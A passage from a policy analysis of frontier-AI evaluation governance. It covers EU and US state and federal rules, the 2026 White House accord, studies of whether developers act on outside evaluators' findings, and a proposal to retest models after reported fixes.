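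Even a public pledge can have legal effects, because consumer law forbids deceptive claims and investors can sue over misleading ones. But the pledge has to be specific enough for a court to tell whether the company broke it. "We will test our models responsibly" is too vague, but "we will run the current edition's cyber test before each release and publish the score" is specific enough.

### The EU code has the largest fines behind it

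The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce severe risks. Signing the code of practice is optional. Developers that sign can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until European harmonised standards are ready, and those that don't must show by other adequate means that they have met the same duties. Under the Act, only harmonised standards, not the code, create a formal presumption of compliance.

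Signing the EU's code of practice mainly gives a developer more certainty. The European Commission has said that it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code, and that other developers may get more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta refused to sign in 2025 and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the AI Act's duties apply to both.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. Proving a breach is difficult, because the code calls for valid tests and strong elicitation but doesn't specify the method. If a company spent only one afternoon prompting its model to elicit capabilities, the Commission would have to show that this was inadequate.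 Joint guidelines that set a minimum number of expert hours would make that much easier, even if the AI Office didn't formally recognise them.

### American states regulate different parts of the problem

No state has yet combined compulsory testing, qualified evaluators and a common method.

| Law | What it requires or creates | What it relies on for method |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | The developer's own framework |
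| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | The developer's own framework |
| Illinois SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year | No settled audit standard exists yet |
| California SB 813, passed in September 2026 | The state can designate IVOs; developers have no duty to use one | Each evaluator's own documented methods |
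| Connecticut HB 5222, passed in May 2026 | The state can select up to five IVOs for a pilot | Risk standards set by the state |

SB 53 requires each large developer to describe how it approaches national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, but it doesn't name any particular document. Joint guidelines could count as agreed best practices, in which case a developer that ignored a widely used edition would at least be expected to explain why.

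The law also makes a developer's own framework enforceable, with fines of up to $1 million for violating it. Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody knows yet what counts as a violation. Because the state will judge each developer against a framework the developer wrote, a cautious lawyer would advise vague wording. The fine is also small for the largest companies. A $1 million fine is 0.002% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion, though fines for several violations could add up. New York's maximum is the same for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

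Illinois goes further by requiring outside audits. According to Kalkar and colleagues, these audits cover catastrophic risk and must be done by qualified professionals. The first are due in 2028, which is also the year by which would-be IVOs in California must be designated. A California IVO would therefore be an obvious candidate to do the Illinois audits, which will supply the customers that California's system for recognising evaluators does not.

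A separate California law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, and Virginia has asked a state commission to study whether IVOs would be useful. Kalkar and colleagues note that many of these laws and bills acknowledge the lack of standards for assessing AI systems or the IVOs themselves, and refer instead to existing guidance from governments, standards bodies and academics. Joint guidelines would be useful if the first edition came out before the Illinois audits began. Otherwise, the first auditors would have to choose their own criteria, and companies would have a reason to defend the criteria they had already met.

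### Three proposals in Congress

In June 2026, members of the House of Representatives released a discussion draft that would make CAISSI the main licensing body for IVOs that assess frontier models. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would have IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department assess large frontier developers every six months. That is twice as often as the audits in Illinois and matches the interval suggested earlier for replacing test questions.

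By early December, Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI before it, which Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they demand of developers:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
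- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A law that specifies less depends more on outside documents. If a law set no binding standards, an assessor would have to take the pass marks from elsewhere, most likely from the developers' own frameworks or from independent guidelines. A regulator that approved each release would also need a method, but it could write its own and keep it secret.

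None of the three is law. Opinion polls show public support for rules of this kind. In one cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 86% of Americans supported compulsory independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. But President Trump still opposed federal legislation in the autumn, according to Duball, so the state laws will probably matter more to a first edition of the guidelines.

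### A testing framework that outsiders can't read

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements, such as its unpublished framework for testing frontier models under Executive Order 14409. It was unclear whether the framework was final. The White House said on 3 August that it was, Wang reported. But the next day, companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic travelled to Washington to review what Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described as the current draft.

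Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but it's harder to see why the public can't know which kinds of model qualify for testing or what a company must do after a bad result.

Developers may take part anyway, because the government has other powers. In June it placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect took both models off the market, and then worked with the company to strengthen their security before release. After that, a developer could reasonably see a voluntary test as the safer choice. The government can stop a release without guidelines, but guidelines would add predictability, because without them no other developer could tell in advance which result would lead to the same treatment.

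### The pledge of 29 September

On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short accord with the president. It is titled "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised "robust internal controls", an outside auditor to check whether those controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The controls cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and the companies agreed to make sure their models don't break into other systems.

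The accord is less than 400 words long and states no way to hold a company liable for a breach, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework". Microsoft did not sign the accord.

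Supporters see the pledge as a first step. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, regards it as a largely positive move towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open. According to the pledge's text, later laws might adopt its four steps. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked in an AFP interview who would punish a company that broke its promise, but he also thought companies couldn't simply ignore such a code while demands for regulation were growing.

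A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, follows up on the pledge. It has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). When it started work in October, it told developers to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). In December it agreed the first deadlines with the six companies (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

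These dates are an improvement, because outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor on time. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order is also odd, since a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to check. The company will then write those standards itself. If it instead adopted an edition of joint guidelines, it would have a stronger claim to independent checking than the accord requires.

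Earlier pledges give some idea of whether developers would follow the guidelines. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies promised that their own staff and outsiders would try to break their models, and intended the promises to last until regulation replaced them. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on how well their public conduct matched those commitments. The average score was about half the available points, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft, though some may have had good security that they didn't describe in public. Most of the companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024 did publish the safety frameworks they had promised.

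The newest pledge is even broader. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft have agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI. Companies seem willing to sign general statements and to keep promises to publish something, but they have a poorer record on promises that outsiders can't easily check.

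### What companies did after outsiders found a danger

Testing a model achieves little if its developer ignores the result. The largest study of whether outside evaluations change what developers do is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

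The researchers classified a minority of the findings, 211, as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, judged by the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a public response from the company. They counted a response only if it was a specific measure proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding.

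The study found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). It found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The 86% could overstate the share of warnings that companies ignored, because a developer that quietly fixed a weakness, or announced a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. If companies had silently dealt with half of the 154 findings counted as unanswered, the true response rate would be 57%, not 14%. Developers have ordinary reasons for silence, since describing a fix can reveal the weakness to attackers and admitting a fault can invite a lawsuit.

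The selection of reports probably leaves out some successes too. When an evaluator finds a problem before release and the developer corrects it, the published report may describe only the corrected model. But a developer that credits an evaluator might have made the same change after its own tests. The study had no comparison group of similar weaknesses that nobody reported, so it can't show how many of the 25 documented responses happened because of the evaluation.

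The study does establish that outsiders usually can't tell what became of a warning. A customer who reads that a model's safeguards failed can't know whether the failure still matters, and the next evaluator may spend weeks testing for a weakness that the company has already fixed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't order anyone to act on its recommendations. By law, the transport department must reply in writing within 90 days to any recommendation addressed to it. The board publishes the exchange and classifies each reply as acceptable or unacceptable. Recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. That rate somewhat overstates the board's influence, because it can choose recommendations that it expects people to accept, and regulators can turn them into rules. But replying takes little effort, and AI guidelines could include the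 same requirement. A developer would state within 90 days that it had fixed the problem, planned to fix it by a given date, or disagreed, with reasons. It could share details of a dangerous weakness with the evaluator alone.

### What the framework scores measure

Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' promises instead of their responses, using criteria from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

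They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get by copying the highest-scoring company on each criterion. Suppose one company scores 60% on the first of two equally weighted criteria and zero on the second, and another does the reverse. Each averages 30%, but the peer ceiling is 60%. Across all the criteria, the peer ceiling was 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median company | Best practice of all companies combined |
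|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

A company could therefore improve a great deal by adopting practices its competitors had already committed to, and it could hardly call those practices impossible. The bottom row matters most for evaluation guidelines because even a company that copied all its rivals would score lowest there, lacking most of what Stelling and colleagues looked for in risk analysis. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Guidelines that only collected the industry's current practices would leave this gap, so the drafters would have to write some of the thresholds themselves.

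The low scores deserve a somewhat lenient reading. The criteria come from industries that have had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that AI risk management is still young. Scoring also involves judgement, and several companies have revised their frameworks since the study. Most importantly, the scores measure written commitments rather than conduct, so a careful company with a short document would score much worse than one that copied an impressive text and ignored it.

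Stelling and colleagues therefore can't tell whether a company keeps its promises, the Belfer researchers can't see the good work it does in private, and neither study's number measures how safe the models are.

### Better practice or more paperwork?

The critics' case starts with what developers already publish. A 2025 post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, complains that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported test results but usually didn't explain why those results meant a model was safe. Some of the scores looked high enough to suggest that the model was unsafe.

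Most of this testing also happens inside the companies. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, and found that 68% were internal. That leaves an average of about two outside evaluations per card, and the developers paid for some of those.

A written framework may not help when a company is in a hurry. Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. Executives asked for faster testing, and the appropriate security checks did not take place, even though OpenAI had a published safety framework throughout. However, the day before the White House accord, OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns, although a delay was bound to cost it money. Internal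 tests can evidently change a major decision, but one example doesn't show how often they do.

Other industries have tried the same ideas for longer. After the Bhopal disaster, the American chemical industry adopted a safety programme called Responsible Care, which at first had neither outside checks nor penalties. King and Lenox (2000) found that its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than comparable companies outside it. The programme may have attracted dirtier companies that wanted a better reputation, and membership may have relieved them of pressure to change.

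A legal duty works better, but only up to a point. A 2007 American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to report their results, usually within a year. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined 4,209 trials that were due to report and found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. Regulators could impose large daily fines but had not yet imposed any. Compliance in California and New York could be similarly incomplete if nobody reads the frameworks that developers file.

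The factory audits in Gujarat had a better outcome, and the main difference was that someone independent repeated the measurements. This suggests that guidelines are most likely to improve practice where an outsider can check the result. The risk that they produce only paperwork is highest where they ask a developer to describe what it does. This evidence is tentative, because pollution is easier to measure than a model's dangers and no one has run a comparable experiment on AI companies.

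The maintainer could find out whether outside evaluations change what developers do by having evaluators retest models. Suppose an evaluator finds 20 ways around a model's safeguards. Ninety days later, the developer reports that it has fixed all of them, and the evaluator tries the original 20 again along with 20 close variants. If none of the originals works but 15 of the variants do, the developer has blocked the listed examples without fixing the underlying weakness. Publishing a tally of these retests for each company would measure the effect of evaluations much better than counting announcements.
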